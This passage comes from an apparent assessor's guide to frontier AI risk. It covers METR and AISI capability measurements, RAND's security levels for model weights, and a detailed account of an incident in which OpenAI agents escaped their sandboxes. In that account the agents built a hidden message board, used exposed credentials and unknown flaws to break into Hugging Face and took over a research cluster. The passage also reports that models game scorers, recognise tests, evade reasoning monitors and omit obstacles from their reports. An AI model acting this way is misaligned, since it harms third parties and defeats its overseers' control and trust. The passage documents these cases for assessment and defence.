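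| AISI's calculation from METR's data, 80% success, since late 2024 | 4.2 months | 7 times |
| METR in January 2026, models since 2023 | 131 days | 7 times |
| METR's November 2026 update, as Faisal reports it | 3.6 months | 10 times |
| METR in January 2026, models since 2024 | 89 days | 17 times |

Much of the spread comes from the starting date. If progress sped up around 2024, a trend line fitted from 2019 includes the slower years before that and gives a longer doubling time than one fitted from 2024. The choice of tasks matters too. When METR (2026) moved to a larger set of tasks in January, the doubling time since 2023 fell from 165 days to 131, and the doubling time since 2024 from 109 to 89. METR re-estimated only 14 of its 33 models for that revision, and in March it corrected a mistake in its calculations. Because the 89-day estimate covers few models over a short period and predates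 the correction, an assessor should treat it as the fast end of the range. The table of horizons shows about four and a half doublings from o3 to Astra in under seventeen months, or one every 3.7 months, which is close to METR's latest figure.

Some doublings of the time horizon also take more progress than others. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted METR's results on 228 tasks without assuming that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of the time a task takes humans. Between two and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from three minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to five hours, though both are tenfold increases. In Lee's list, the time horizon rose from four minutes with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 40 minutes with o1 in December 2024, which covers most of the easy range. Every model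 since o3 has been past that range, so the recent doublings are harder to dismiss.

METR treats the human times as exactly known, another weak point, which ErnestScribbler (2026) tested in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*. Allowing for uncertainty in those times moved the doubling time by less than 10% in every variation. The horizons were less robust. Counting people's failed attempts raised them by 28% to 47%, and a consistent error in the human times, as large as the spread between individuals, would shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. The doubling time could still change if METR gave its harder tasks to stronger people, but ErnestScribbler did not have the data to test that. Even so, an assessor can put more weight on the growth rate than on any one model's horizon.

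### What happens above 16 hours

METR can only estimate a model's time horizon if the model fails some tasks, and by early 2026 the best models were failing very few. Cotra reports a 95% confidence interval for Claude Opus 4.6 of 5.3 to 66 hours. She explains that there are few long tasks and that METR has guessed how long most of them take people, rather than measuring it. Lee quotes METR's David Rein insisting that the description of these estimates as "extremely noisy" is meant literally.

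The first set of tasks ranged in length from one second to 16 hours, according to METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025). On 8 May 2026, the day it added Claude Mythos Preview, METR posted a notice that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable with its existing tasks. A reading of 30 hours on that set would have depended more on the shape of the curve fitted to the results than on the model's performance.

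METR tried to get past this limit in its November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). It added tasks that it estimates would take people far longer, along with more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). The figure of a working week for Astra is therefore better founded than a 40-hour reading would have been in May, but it probably still relies on estimates of how long people would take.

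Models were weaker at open-ended tasks. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff considered none of the results useful. Models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. So the week-long horizon applies to work with a checkable answer. Much of hacking is work of that kind, because an attacker can check a stolen password by trying it on the server.

### AISI's cyber tests

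AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, from May 2026, measures hacking directly, using a set of narrow tasks such as working out what an unfamiliar program does or breaking into a website. AISI timed experts on over a third of the tasks and used experts' estimates for the rest. With each try limited to 2.5 million tokens, the fragments of text that a model reads and writes, Claude Sonnet 4.5 had an 80% cyber horizon of 16 minutes.

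In November 2025, AISI estimated that this horizon doubled every eight months. By February 2026, it had lowered its estimate to 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. Leaving out any single model changed that figure only to between 4.1 and 5.0 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then performed well above both trends. AISI says it is unclear whether they are an isolated jump or part of a faster trend.

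These tasks had become too easy as well. Only six of them take an expert eight hours or more, and the longest takes twelve. Mythos Preview solved all six every time. GPT-5.5 solved five every time, and the sixth every time after AISI lifted the token limit. Without the limit, models succeed so often that AISI can't calculate a time horizon. The limit keeps old and new models comparable, but an attacker who can pay for more tokens has no reason to stay within it.

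AISI's two cyber ranges are harder. A range is a simulated company network that the agent has to attack from start to finish. The one called "The Last Ones" takes 32 steps. The agent starts with a foothold inside the network and can use up to 100 million tokens, though AISI thinks it would perform better with more.

| Range | Claude Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|
| The Last Ones (32 steps) | 6 of 10 attempts | 3 of 10 attempts |
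| Cooling Tower | 3 of 10 attempts | No completion reported |

Computing's *Claude Mythos Preview shows "unprecedented" attack capability, warns AI Safety Institute* reported that an earlier version of Mythos Preview was the first AI system to finish all 32 steps. The results in the table come from a newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model), which was the first to finish Cooling Tower. Because a model can improve at cyberattacks while keeping the same name, an assessor who records only "Mythos Preview" has not identified which version AISI tested.

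Ten attempts are too few to rank the two models on The Last Ones. If the models were equally good, a gap at least as wide as six completions to three would still occur by chance more than a third of the time. But the results do show that both models can sometimes finish, which matters more for security than which one is better.

The length of these attacks also helps explain why such results can arrive suddenly. If an agent gets each of 32 steps right 90% of the time, with no second chances, it finishes about 3% of its attempts. At 98% per step, it finishes about half. Real agents do get second chances, so these figures aren't estimates for any model, but they show how a modest gain in reliability can turn an agent that almost never completes an attack into one that often does.

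### What OpenAI means by High and Critical

OpenAI defines its cyber levels by what a model can do and doesn't tie them to test scores. Under its April 2025 *Preparedness Framework*, a model is High if it removes existing bottlenecks to carrying out cyberattacks at scale, for example by automating whole operations against reasonably hardened targets or by automating the discovery and exploitation of flaws that matter in practice. A model is Critical if it can find and exploit unknown flaws unaided, as described earlier, or if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only the goal.

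A High model makes attacks cheaper and more common, and a Critical model does without human help what few human teams can do. AISI's ranges aren't enough to decide whether a model meets either rating. An agent that finishes The Last Ones has automated most of an operation, which resembles High, but the network was small and had no defenders. For Critical, the most useful evidence would be a record of previously unknown flaws the model found in well-maintained software, with working exploits and an account of how much people helped.

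Since rating Astra Critical, OpenAI has given the same rating to GPT-6.2 Astra and GPT-6.2 Sol. OpenAI calls them its most capable released models for cybersecurity in their system card (a developer's report on a new model's tests), as quoted in thezvi's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*. That ranks them against OpenAI's earlier models. To check the Critical rating, an assessor would look in the card for how many targets the tests used, who maintained them, and whether anyone was defending them. A rating can also be a precaution, as the companies' 2025 decisions on biological weapons were.

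The scale has no level above Critical. If every new flagship model is rated Critical, the rating will no longer reflect improvements, and only measurements like AISI's will show whether the next model is slightly or vastly better at breaking into systems. The rating also can't be compared across companies. Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is significant help to attackers, and Anthropic's current policy has no cyberattack threshold, so Mythos Preview has no rating to compare with Astra's.

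### What the tests leave out

Some omissions make agents look more dangerous than they are. In *Against the METR graph*, Witkin cites METR's own list of ways its tasks differ from real work. Few of the tasks penalize mistakes or require the agent to conserve a limited resource, and none involves other agents, whether as partners or opponents. Witkin concludes that the benchmark provides almost no evidence about whether AI will replace workers or cause catastrophes. For security, the most important difference is that mistakes are rarely penalized. A clumsy step wastes some tokens on an AISI range, but on a network with a competent security team it may set off an alarm and end the attack. AISI says its results don't show how well these abilities would work against defended systems, and it is adding active defences to its tests.

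Other omissions can make time horizons understate what agents could do. METR counts a task as long only if it can't be split into independent pieces. A thousand one-hour problems count as a one-hour task done a thousand times, and searching an enormous text for one detail doesn't count as long either. This rule is sensible for measuring how well an agent manages a complicated job. But a search for one weak server among ten thousand can be split, and a company that runs a thousand copies of an agent can divide the search among them. A group of agents with modest horizons could therefore do damage that couldn't be predicted from any single agent's horizon.

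Cheating can also inflate an agent's score. An agent may pass a task without doing it, for instance by finding the answer file or tampering with the scoring program, which researchers call reward hacking. METR searches its runs for this with software and by hand, and several people review the suspicious ones before it settles the score. If an agent passes five out of ten long tasks, two of them by cheating, its success rate without cheating is 30%, and its horizon is shorter. Yet the two runs with cheating may be the ones a security team most needs to read, because they show how the agent got around a control. An assessor should ask for the score both with and without such runs, and for the transcripts.

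Some models can also tell when they are being tested. OpenAI reports that GPT-6.2 Astra showed more signs of this than GPT-6 Astra. It was also better, in some tests, at evading monitors that read its written reasoning. A model that recognises a test might hide an ability, which would make its scores too low, or behave unusually well, which would make it look too safe. thezvi worries about hidden abilities in OpenAI's biological tests, where some scores fell slightly, though such a small drop is weak evidence of hiding. Good behaviour in tests is still weaker evidence of good behaviour at work when a model recognises tests more often.

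All these scores measure what an agent can do when asked, not what it tends to do unasked. An agent that is superb at hacking but always stays within its permissions is mainly a problem if someone steals it, but even a mediocre hacker is a problem for its owner today if it keeps testing its boundaries. On most of OpenAI's alignment tests, the GPT-6.2 models behaved much like GPT-6 Astra, though they were more likely to leave out known obstacles when reporting on their work. A more capable model with similar tendencies can still pose a greater risk, because the same rare lapse can do more damage. OpenAI's agents had already broken into a real company, Hugging Face, in July.

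### Slower progress on real work

Inside AI companies, agents do much worse than METR's chart might suggest. OpenAI's *Research acceleration*, from November 2026, estimates that between March and October the share of its researchers' tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46% for tasks of two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% for tasks of four to eight hours. Agents succeeded 79% of the time at monitoring training runs but only 25% of the time at writing the software that runs finished models. According to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*, agents also need close supervision, because work that looks finished can contain mistakes that take people a long time to correct.

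METR's formula allows a rough comparison. Fitting it to OpenAI's two October figures, using the middle of each range of hours, gives a 50% horizon of a little over two hours, compared with METR's estimate of a working week for Astra. The March figures give about 50 minutes. The horizon on OpenAI's own work was therefore still growing, doubling in around five months, though more slowly than METR's latest doubling time of 3.6 months. Two data points for each month are too few to support a stronger conclusion.

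Naam makes a stronger claim from the same data in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. He calculates that, at 80% success, OpenAI's agents can complete tasks of about 16 minutes and Google's about nine, while estimates built on METR's chart are 33 and 41 times as long. His OpenAI figure includes his own allowance for ambiguous tasks and faulty tools. He also finds that the length of task OpenAI's agents could complete at 80% success grew far more slowly from June to October than those estimates predicted. Part of the gap was predictable because METR times people who are new to the task, and a specialist can be up to ten times faster.

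Naam's result is compatible with steady growth in the 50% horizon. The rough fit above puts OpenAI's 80% horizon at about 13 minutes in March and 16 in October, so it hardly changed. These values lie far outside the range of the data and are not reliable on their own. Agents now finish some long tasks they used to fail, but they still fail too many short ones for anyone to rely on them.

That unreliability is a serious handicap in research but a smaller one in hacking. Research has to be good enough for someone to use, whereas a break-in can succeed with ugly code and after many failed attempts, as long as nobody notices them. Companies also train models most effectively on work that a program can check, which includes much of hacking. Cyber ability may therefore be growing faster than research ability.

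There is also evidence of faster progress. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports that METR examined Anthropic's internal data from 12 August to 29 October 2026. METR concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks nearly twice as fast as it had from March 2024 to October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. It attributed roughly 80% of the speed-up to the use of AI in research. Naam cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who find that higher spending and other inputs seem to explain much of the speed-up. Outsiders can't settle the question, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence METR considered most useful. METR also warns that the index behind its estimate covers easily checked tasks and may overstate the real improvement.

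### A capability profile for one model

An assessor can put all this on one page per model, and should date the page because a new checkpoint, a larger token budget or wider permissions can make it wrong. The page should also show which results are missing. The example covers Claude Mythos Preview, using measurements public as of May 2026.

| What to record | Claude Mythos Preview |
|---|---|
| Exact version | AISI used a newer checkpoint, METR an early version |
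| General horizon | 50%: 16 hours or more, beyond METR's reliable range. 80%: about 4 hours, as Naam reads METR's chart |
| Narrow cyber tasks | Solved all six of AISI's longest tasks every time |
| Complete attacks | The Last Ones, 6 of 10; Cooling Tower, 3 of 10 |
| Test conditions | 2.5 million tokens per narrow task, up to 100 million on ranges; foothold supplied; no defenders |
| Developer's cyber rating | None on a scale comparable to OpenAI's |
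| Score with and without cheating | METR screens for cheating; ask for both scores |
| Signs that it recognises tests | No figure from AISI or METR; ask Anthropic |
| Many copies working together | No figure from AISI or METR; ask Anthropic |
| Success on real work | No figure from AISI or METR; ask for results by type of task |
| What it does unasked | Needs separate evidence from its behaviour in use |
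| Tools and permissions inside the company | Ask Anthropic, and compare them with the test conditions |

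## Judging protection against theft

Whether a model is well enough protected depends on who wants to steal it and how much they would spend. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024), the source of the SL1 to SL5 scale, gives a method for judging this. RAND's researchers interviewed 32 experts, including government security officials and senior staff at AI companies. With their help, the researchers sorted attackers into five classes, listed the ways to steal a model, and described what it would take to stop each class.

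### Attackers and security levels

RAND classifies operations rather than organisations. An intelligence agency's routine operations fall in the fourth class, but an operation against a company that the agency has made its top priority falls in the fifth. Operations in each class can do everything that those in weaker classes can. Each security level should stop operations in the class with the same number, and it includes all the measures of the levels below.

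| Level | Attacks it should mostly stop | Examples of what it adds | Independent layers of defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs, and skilled hackers attacking at random | Software updates, multifactor login, a cloud provider's data centres | None specified |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making untargeted or moderate efforts | Weights only on servers; logs of all sensitive actions; outside security reviews | None specified |
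| SL3 | Major criminal groups, industrial spies, disgruntled employees | Access only through software that makes copying hard; an insider-threat programme; elite outside testers | 2 |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Isolated storage; hardware limits on outgoing data; encryption of the weights even in use | 4 |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Storage on a network with no outside connection; hardware and software made in-house or by extremely reliable suppliers | 8 |

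The top states can run the operations in the SL4 row more than 100 times a year, but they run those in the SL5 row only a handful of times.

The number of layers matters because, from SL3 up, a company has to assume that the attacker already has some access or knows about a flaw that nobody else does. If an attacker has a 30% chance of getting through any one layer, and the layers are independent, the chance of getting through two is 9%, through four 0.8%, and through eight less than 0.01%. Most of that gain disappears if one administrator's account opens all eight.

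RAND describes its lists of measures as a starting point, not a compliance standard. The scale also doesn't determine which level a given model needs. That depends on the model's abilities and who is likely to try to steal it.

### Thirty-eight ways to steal a model

Of the 38 routes on RAND's list, 15 are what most people would call hacking, such as exploiting flaws in software, stealing passwords, or finding a badly protected copy of the weights. Five are specific to AI, such as reconstructing a model from its answers. The other 18 go through buildings, equipment, suppliers and people, and include bribing an employee, planting a job candidate, picking up the faint signals hardware gives off and, at the extreme, a military takeover.

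A company could therefore have excellent network security and be open to nearly half the attacks on the list. RAND warns that investing in defenses against one category of attack doesn't make up for gaps in another, because a thief needs only one complete path to the weights.

The experts scored each route from 1 to 5 for each class of attacker, based on how likely a single operation is to succeed against an average technology company with SL1 protection. RAND then placed the defence against each route in the lowest security level whose attackers scored above 1. Eight routes scored 1 for the three weaker classes and higher for states. A security team that has dealt only with criminals may have no plan for those eight.

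These scores understate the threat from an attacker who can keep trying. They are also from 2024, and AI has helped attackers since then. In *Security*, a talk on 30 May 2025, Thiergart (2025) mentioned that someone had just used OpenAI's o3 to find an unknown flaw in the core of the Linux operating system. In its September threat report, Anthropic (2026) wrote that AI lets attackers work faster and more widely with fewer resources. A group that belonged in RAND's second class in 2024 may now be able to do what only the third class could then, so an assessor should treat the 2024 scores as minimums.

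### Secrets small enough to remember

Weights are large files on known machines, but the methods a company used to train them may fit in a few lines of code or in an engineer's memory. Limiting outgoing data does not protect these methods. *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) extended RAND's approach to them, identifying 44 routes by which they could leak and defining another five security levels.

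These secrets are valuable because they reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance. Between 2012 and 2023, better methods halved the amount needed about every eight months. At that rate, two years of progress cuts it to an eighth. A thief would gain less than that, since much of the progress came from published research.

The experts whom Brass-Gershovich and colleagues consulted rated leaks through people as highly feasible for every class of attacker, including amateurs. For example, an employee may say too much at a conference. The main remedy is compartmentalisation, in which each person and system holds only part of the secret. The first two security levels cost a company little, and the third adds formal document classification and a programme against insider threats. The top two may require shielded rooms, government-standard vetting, and limits on researchers'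 travel and communication.

A company can reasonably choose different levels for its weights and its methods, such as level 4 for weights and level 2 for methods, an example given by Brass-Gershovich and colleagues. An assessor should therefore ask for both levels, because a company that says "we are at level 4" could still be leaving its methods almost unguarded.

Higher levels also take a long time to build. SL5 requires a company to rethink how it builds data centres, and RAND expects some of that work to take years. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues advise any company that might eventually need the top levels to start planning its buildings, staff vetting and supply-chain checks now. Thiergart co-leads the SL5 Task Force, a group of about 40 people from across the industry. It aims to make SL5 available to American AI companies within three years of her talk, or by mid-2028.

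These lead times are awkward for if-then frameworks, because a company that waits until a model crosses a threshold before ordering the hardware will have the model long before it has the protection.

### A worked example

In May 2026, Claude Mythos Preview completed AISI's 32-step simulated attack in six of ten attempts. A thief with its weights could run as many copies as they could afford, without Anthropic's safeguards or monitoring.

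Stealing a model is worth at most what the cheapest alternative costs. Training a comparable model costs hundreds of millions of dollars, so a thief who needs one immediately could spend tens of millions on stealing it and still save money. Theft is worth much less to someone who can wait for an equivalent open model.

Criminals would probably be interested. The creators of SamSam, ransomware that exploited flaws several years old, had reportedly earned $5.9 million by 2018, according to RAND. A group of that size might invest one or two million dollars. RAND uses $500,000 as an illustrative price for a way to run code on someone's computer through the Chrome browser, so the group could afford two to four of these.

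States can spend far more. RAND cites an estimate that North Korea spends $400 million to $800 million a year on cyber operations. One percent of the lower figure would buy eight of those Chrome tools to use against a single target. The US Defense Department budgeted at least $3.7 billion for cyber operations in 2020. A state can do more than these sums would buy, because it already has many of the tools and can reuse them.

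Based on its cyber ability alone, Mythos Preview needs about SL4. Protecting it from the criminals requires SL3, and protecting it from the states requires SL4. SL5 would be necessary if one of the most capable states made stealing it a top priority. Hacking ability alone seems a weak reason to do that, because those states already employ many hackers and would mainly gain speed and scale. They would have a much better reason to steal a model that could automate AI research.

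Anthropic says it protects its models at ASL-3, which doesn't cover the most sophisticated state attackers and is about one level below the protection judged necessary here. Google DeepMind recommends SL2 for such models, which is two levels below.

The result depends heavily on who the thief is assumed to be. Someone who worries only about criminals would require SL3, and Anthropic would then fall short mostly in its protection against insiders. SL2 is harder to justify, because choosing it means assuming that well-organised criminals won't seriously try to steal a tool that is very useful to them.

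### What ASL-3 covers

Despite the similar names, ASL-3 and SL3 are on different scales. Anthropic first applied ASL-3 in May 2025, to Claude Opus 4. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* pointed out at the time that the company had promised in 2023 to define the tests for ASL-4 first and had not done so. The policy had broad capability thresholds for ASL-4 but no tests for warning signs. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that it had changed how its levels worked in October 2024.

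ASL-3 differs most from RAND's scale in its treatment of insiders. Anthropic excluded sophisticated insiders from the threats ASL-3 covers, whereas reducing the risk from insiders is a key goal of RAND's SL3. The exclusion also affects protection against outsiders, because an outsider who takes over an employee's laptop looks like an insider to the company's systems. RAND notes that the same measures work against both. Anthropic's argument that few employees could steal the model is reasonable, but it would be more convincing if the company published how many could.

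Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report is more explicit about the limits. According to ai.rud.is' *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a security blogger's summary, Anthropic designed its protections to stop criminal groups, hacktivists and corporate spies, but not sophisticated insiders or governments that can chain together several unknown flaws. Anthropic says that no frontier developer, itself included, can currently stop those attackers.

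The Risk Report lists ten controls. The table matches them to the nearest measures on RAND's scale, though the match is approximate.

| Anthropic's control | Nearest RAND level |
|---|---|
| Hardware security keys; limits on cloud storage locations | SL2 |
| Two-person approval for access to weights; central monitoring for unusual activity | SL3 |
| Only approved programs can run | SL4 |
| Limits on outgoing data | SL4, if built into hardware |
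| Device authorisation; hourly re-authentication for privileged accounts; divided networks; rejection of privileged actions from unapproved locations | Parts of "zero trust", which RAND tightens from SL1 to SL4 |

"Zero trust" means that a system doesn't trust a user or device just because it is already on the company's network.

The list is consistent with a company near SL3 that has some SL4 measures. It doesn't establish that level, because Anthropic redacted its caveats on six of the ten controls without saying which six. The list also leaves out the isolated storage, encryption in use and four independent layers that SL4 requires. Anthropic's first Risk Report under its current policy also has a section on weight security, so a reader can check whether any control has disappeared between editions.

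Another disclosure in the August report is a reason not to take such lists at face value. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports that filters against biological misuse did not run on contractors' traffic from May 2025 to April 2026. The setting that disabled them also disabled logging of anything they would have caught, as ai.rud.is explains. Although these filters guard against misuse rather than theft, the failure shows that a company can sincerely report a control that isn't working, especially if the same setting can disable both the control and the logging that would reveal the failure.

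### The 18,000 fixes

On 30 November 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wrote that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its own systems. He called the number typical of what AI tools were finding across the industry, according to Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January*. The company had also built highly restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models and was replacing outside software with its own.

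The clusters and the replacement of outside software resemble measures from RAND's top two levels, so Anthropic may well be moving past the position it described in August. But in Mathur's report, Amodei doesn't claim a RAND level or say which attackers the clusters are meant to stop.

The figure of 18,000 issues is hard to interpret. Fixing them improved security, but many presumably existed while Anthropic was describing its protections as adequate. Some could have let a thief reach the weights, and others may have been trivial. An assessor would want to know how many were serious, how long they had existed, and how quickly new ones appear.

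The number of issues not yet found matters more, and a second search can help estimate it. If an independent team found 1,000 issues and 900 were already on Anthropic's list, that would suggest Anthropic had caught about 90% and roughly 2,000 remained. The true number remaining would probably be higher, because both teams would tend to miss the same difficult flaws.

### Estimates for the industry

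In her May 2025 talk, Thiergart estimated that most frontier companies had roughly finished SL2 and were working towards a solid SL3. She thought a few might have begun on SL4, while some were much further behind. She stressed that companies don't publish this information and that the estimate was her own. Her work involves these companies, so the estimate is informed, but it is now a year and a half old and doesn't give each company's level.

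Anthropic's statement of August 2026 is consistent with this. If no developer can stop a state that uses several unknown flaws, it is hard to see how any has fully reached SL4, whose measures assume attackers with many such flaws.

The study of earlier voluntary pledges supports the same conclusion, since it found that companies fulfilled their pledges on weight security least. This evidence is weaker because an outside grader can easily mistake secrecy for neglect, but a company still can't expect credit for protection that nobody outside it has seen.

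### Known thefts and leaks

RAND counts at least one case, and arguably two, in which the weights of one of the most capable models of its time leaked irreversibly. The cases are a Meta language model in March 2023 and a Mistral model whose leak the company's chief executive confirmed in January 2024.

Most public cases involve something other than weights. Thiergart cites a Google engineer who left with more than 500 documents about chip design. Hackers stole source code from Microsoft in 2022. In March 2026, Curry reported on leaked documents in which Anthropic described its unreleased Mythos model (*Leaked Anthropic AI Model Raises 'Unprecedented' Security Concerns*).

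A more serious case followed in April, when contractors at Anthropic's data-labelling suppliers used a flaw in a data collection platform to obtain an access key. The key gave access to models including Mythos Preview for about two weeks. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic cut off the access within 90 minutes of learning about it and says nobody reached the model weights or customer data.

The people who gained access in this case did not need the weights to use the model. An attacker trying to break into one company might need Mythos Preview for only a few days, and a working key would be enough. Anthropic responded quickly once it knew, but two weeks is a long time for unauthorized people to have access to a restricted model. Suppliers with access are one of the 38 routes of attack that RAND lists, and any assessment of a company's security has to include them.

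People can also copy some of a model's abilities through distillation, which means collecting its answers and training another model on them. Anthropic considers such an attack successful if it gathers about 10,000 transcripts or more and clearly improves the copy at risky skills such as hacking. To prevent this, Anthropic shows users summaries of the model's reasoning instead of the original. In the company's tests, its defences clearly reduced what a copy could learn about coding and hacking, but the results for biology were mixed. Anthropic calls the defences "not yet highly robust". It also expects that closing off distillation will make stealing the weights more attractive.

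None of these cases is a confirmed theft of a leading model by a foreign intelligence service. Anthropic's position on open-weight models quotes Vice President Vance's claim that authoritarian regimes "have stolen and used AI", but the passage does not mention a specific theft. The lack of a public case is only slightly reassuring. National security experts told RAND that the vast majority of the major state operations they knew of had never become public. Suppose someone believes there is a 30% chance that a state has stolen a leading model, and that such a theft would have a 10% chance of becoming public. Hearing of no theft should lower their estimate only to about 28%.

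### Whether a company can keep out a state

RAND said in 2024 that SL5 was not currently possible. It also believed that off-the-shelf products and standard practice could not protect an internet-connected system from a determined and capable state. US intelligence agencies have lost their own hacking tools, and attackers reached Iran's nuclear programme. These organisations had stronger reasons for secrecy than an AI company and were used to accepting the inconvenience it causes.

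RAND's experts disagreed sharply about the top security levels. Some thought the measures in SL3 would already stop every attacker, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. The experts agreed much more about SL1 and SL2. An assessor can therefore be fairly confident that a company without the basics is insecure, but much less confident that a company with every SL5 measure is secure.

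There are reasons for optimism, though. RAND left out any measure that would require new research or might be infeasible, so SL5 is mostly a difficult engineering project. Weights are also easier to guard than most secrets because they are large and most users never need to read them directly. SL5 is meant only to stop most top-priority operations, not all of them. Thiergart argues that even partial success would make theft much more expensive, which is useful if the thief has a limited budget or other targets.

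Much of the dispute is about whether strict security is practical. Some of RAND's experts would allow at most a few dozen people to access the weights, while others considered this unnecessary or impractical. Limits on outgoing data were just as controversial. A well-designed interface helps by letting researchers work with a model without being able to copy it. Thiergart believes that the strict compartmentalisation of government programmes would slow AI research too much, and that government security clearances take too long. She also lists as an open question whether a company could still run a model for users at SL5.

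None of these sources measures how much stronger protection slows research. Anthropic recently delayed the start of training for its next model by at least six weeks, partly to improve weight security, in an industry where leading American companies are often only a few months apart. This gives a rough idea of how much delay one company will accept for better protection, but it does not show that six weeks is enough to reach SL4.

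SL4 seems a more useful goal than SL5 for the next few years. It would stop most routine state operations, which are far more numerous than top-priority ones, and companies can build much of it with existing technology. But a company that expects to automate AI research soon will also need SL5, and it should already be building for it because the lead times are long.

### Whether theft matters if open models are close behind

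Expensive protection against theft may achieve very little if anyone can soon download an equally capable model. According to ai.rud.is, freely available models such as GLM 5.3 already match Mythos 5, which Anthropic offers by invitation only. The site presents this as opinion and gives no test results. Mathur reports that Amodei puts the gap between American and Chinese models at six to 12 months.

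That gap is still large. If time horizons double every 4.2 months, a six-month lead means a horizon 2.7 times as long, and a 12-month lead means one about seven times as long. A thief who copies a model on the day its training ends gains that whole advantage, but one who copies it nine months later may find an open model that is already nearly as good.

Protection is therefore most valuable early on, during training and internal deployment. A company that reaches its promised security level only on the day of public release has left the weights exposed during some of the months when they were worth the most. It can relax its security once outside tests show that an open model has the same dangerous abilities. A general benchmark score isn't enough evidence, because an open model could match a closed one at coding and still be much worse at hacking.

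Protection against theft also can't stop a rival from building its own model. Anthropic argues that the most dangerous model may be one trained in secret for the Chinese military. But stolen methods would make such a model cheaper to train, so a close race is a reason to protect the methods as well as the weights.

Thiergart gives another reason for strong security even if China has caught up. As AI begins to automate AI research, each side gains more from sabotaging the other's models, and a small, hidden change could waste months of work. Many of the same controls help here, since someone who can't reach the weights can't alter them. But RAND's 2024 scale measures only protection against copying, so a company that reaches SL4 must still show separately that it would notice if someone tampered with its model.

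## Judging containment of a company's own agents

Containment is easier to judge than protection against theft because some of its failures are public. In 2026, agents belonging to OpenAI and Anthropic broke into other organisations' computers, and both companies published accounts of the incidents. An assessor can compare those accounts with what the companies had committed to do. The useful facts about each incident are which protection failed, who noticed, how long that took, and what harm followed.

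### Six weeks of warnings

The best-documented case is from July, when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) traces the break-in to training runs that began in May.

OpenAI's procedures relied mainly on isolation. Agents worked in sandboxes, often without internet access, and most had no permitted way to contact one another. They still needed to install software, so OpenAI gave them access to an internal package service that could fetch programs from the internet. Many agents shared one set of credentials for the service.

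According to OpenAI's *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*, an agent in training got a spreadsheet task on 8 May that was unintentionally impossible because it depended on files the agent couldn't reach. The agent tried to get out through the package service and failed, but left a file there. Four days later, another agent left a note in the service asking for a file it needed. Other agents found such notes and added their own, turning the service into a message board. By 26 May, agents had used a flaw in the service to reach the internet. Around the same time, an internal team saw an agent using the message board, as well as cases of forbidden internet access.

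A month later, OpenAI was running ExploitGym, a test in which an agent has to exploit a given software flaw and bring back a hidden string as proof. On 26 June, agents in this test gained administrator rights over the package service. The next day, a security tool raised an alert. Responders traced the activity to ExploitGym and to an improvised message board, but the on-call staff advised that the run didn't need to be stopped.

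The agents overloaded the service, and it went down late on 4 July. Responders investigated an alert the next day and found that someone had gained administrator control of the service. The responders took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, blocked the vulnerable parts and told the software's maker about the flaw. OpenAI resumed its cyber tests on 7 July.

OpenAI repaired the service without stopping work on the model. The repair fixed one flaw but left the agents as inclined as before to look for others. On 8 July they were back on the internet through a different flaw in the same service, and they had built a new message board. OpenAI reports that it did not halt all training and use of the model chiefly responsible until 25 July.

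OpenAI says that the leaders who handled the outage did not know about the message board or see what it meant. But one team had seen it in May, and the responders of 27 June had also identified it. So the company had the information it needed before the outage, but that information had not reached the people deciding whether to restart.

### The break-in

Many of the ExploitGym tasks were probably impossible. OpenAI's models had never solved 198 of the 898 tasks, and those 198 made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the message board. Agents that could not solve a task honestly looked for another way to get a passing score.

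On 9 July, one of the agents broke into an application that a customer was running on Modal, a cloud platform, and agents later used it as a base. On 10 July, another agent found 14 working Hugging Face credentials that users had exposed on the internet, and it shared them on the board. Between 11 and 13 July, agents combined such credentials with previously unknown flaws to run their own code on 41 of Hugging Face's production machines. They gained the equivalent of administrator rights over one cluster and downloaded four private code repositories.

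None of this raised their scores. Most of the agents had already found the right answer by cheating, but they believed the scoring program would also check how they had found it, which OpenAI's version did not do.

Hugging Face noticed the attack before OpenAI did. On 16 July it announced that it had caught and contained an attack by an autonomous agent, but it did not know whose agent it was, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*. OpenAI contacted Hugging Face the next day, as a customer checking on its own data. OpenAI's own alert came on 19 July, when agents running a different internal model found keys that earlier agents had left behind and took control of an OpenAI research cluster. OpenAI did not connect the two events until 20 July. During the clean-up, staff removed 22 administrator accounts that agents had created.

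OpenAI raised the alert that led to the discovery 11 days after the renewed escape on 8 July, and nearly eight weeks after the first internet access in May. The longer figure is a fairer measure of the delay, because staff had already seen the May access and the same message-board behaviour came back.

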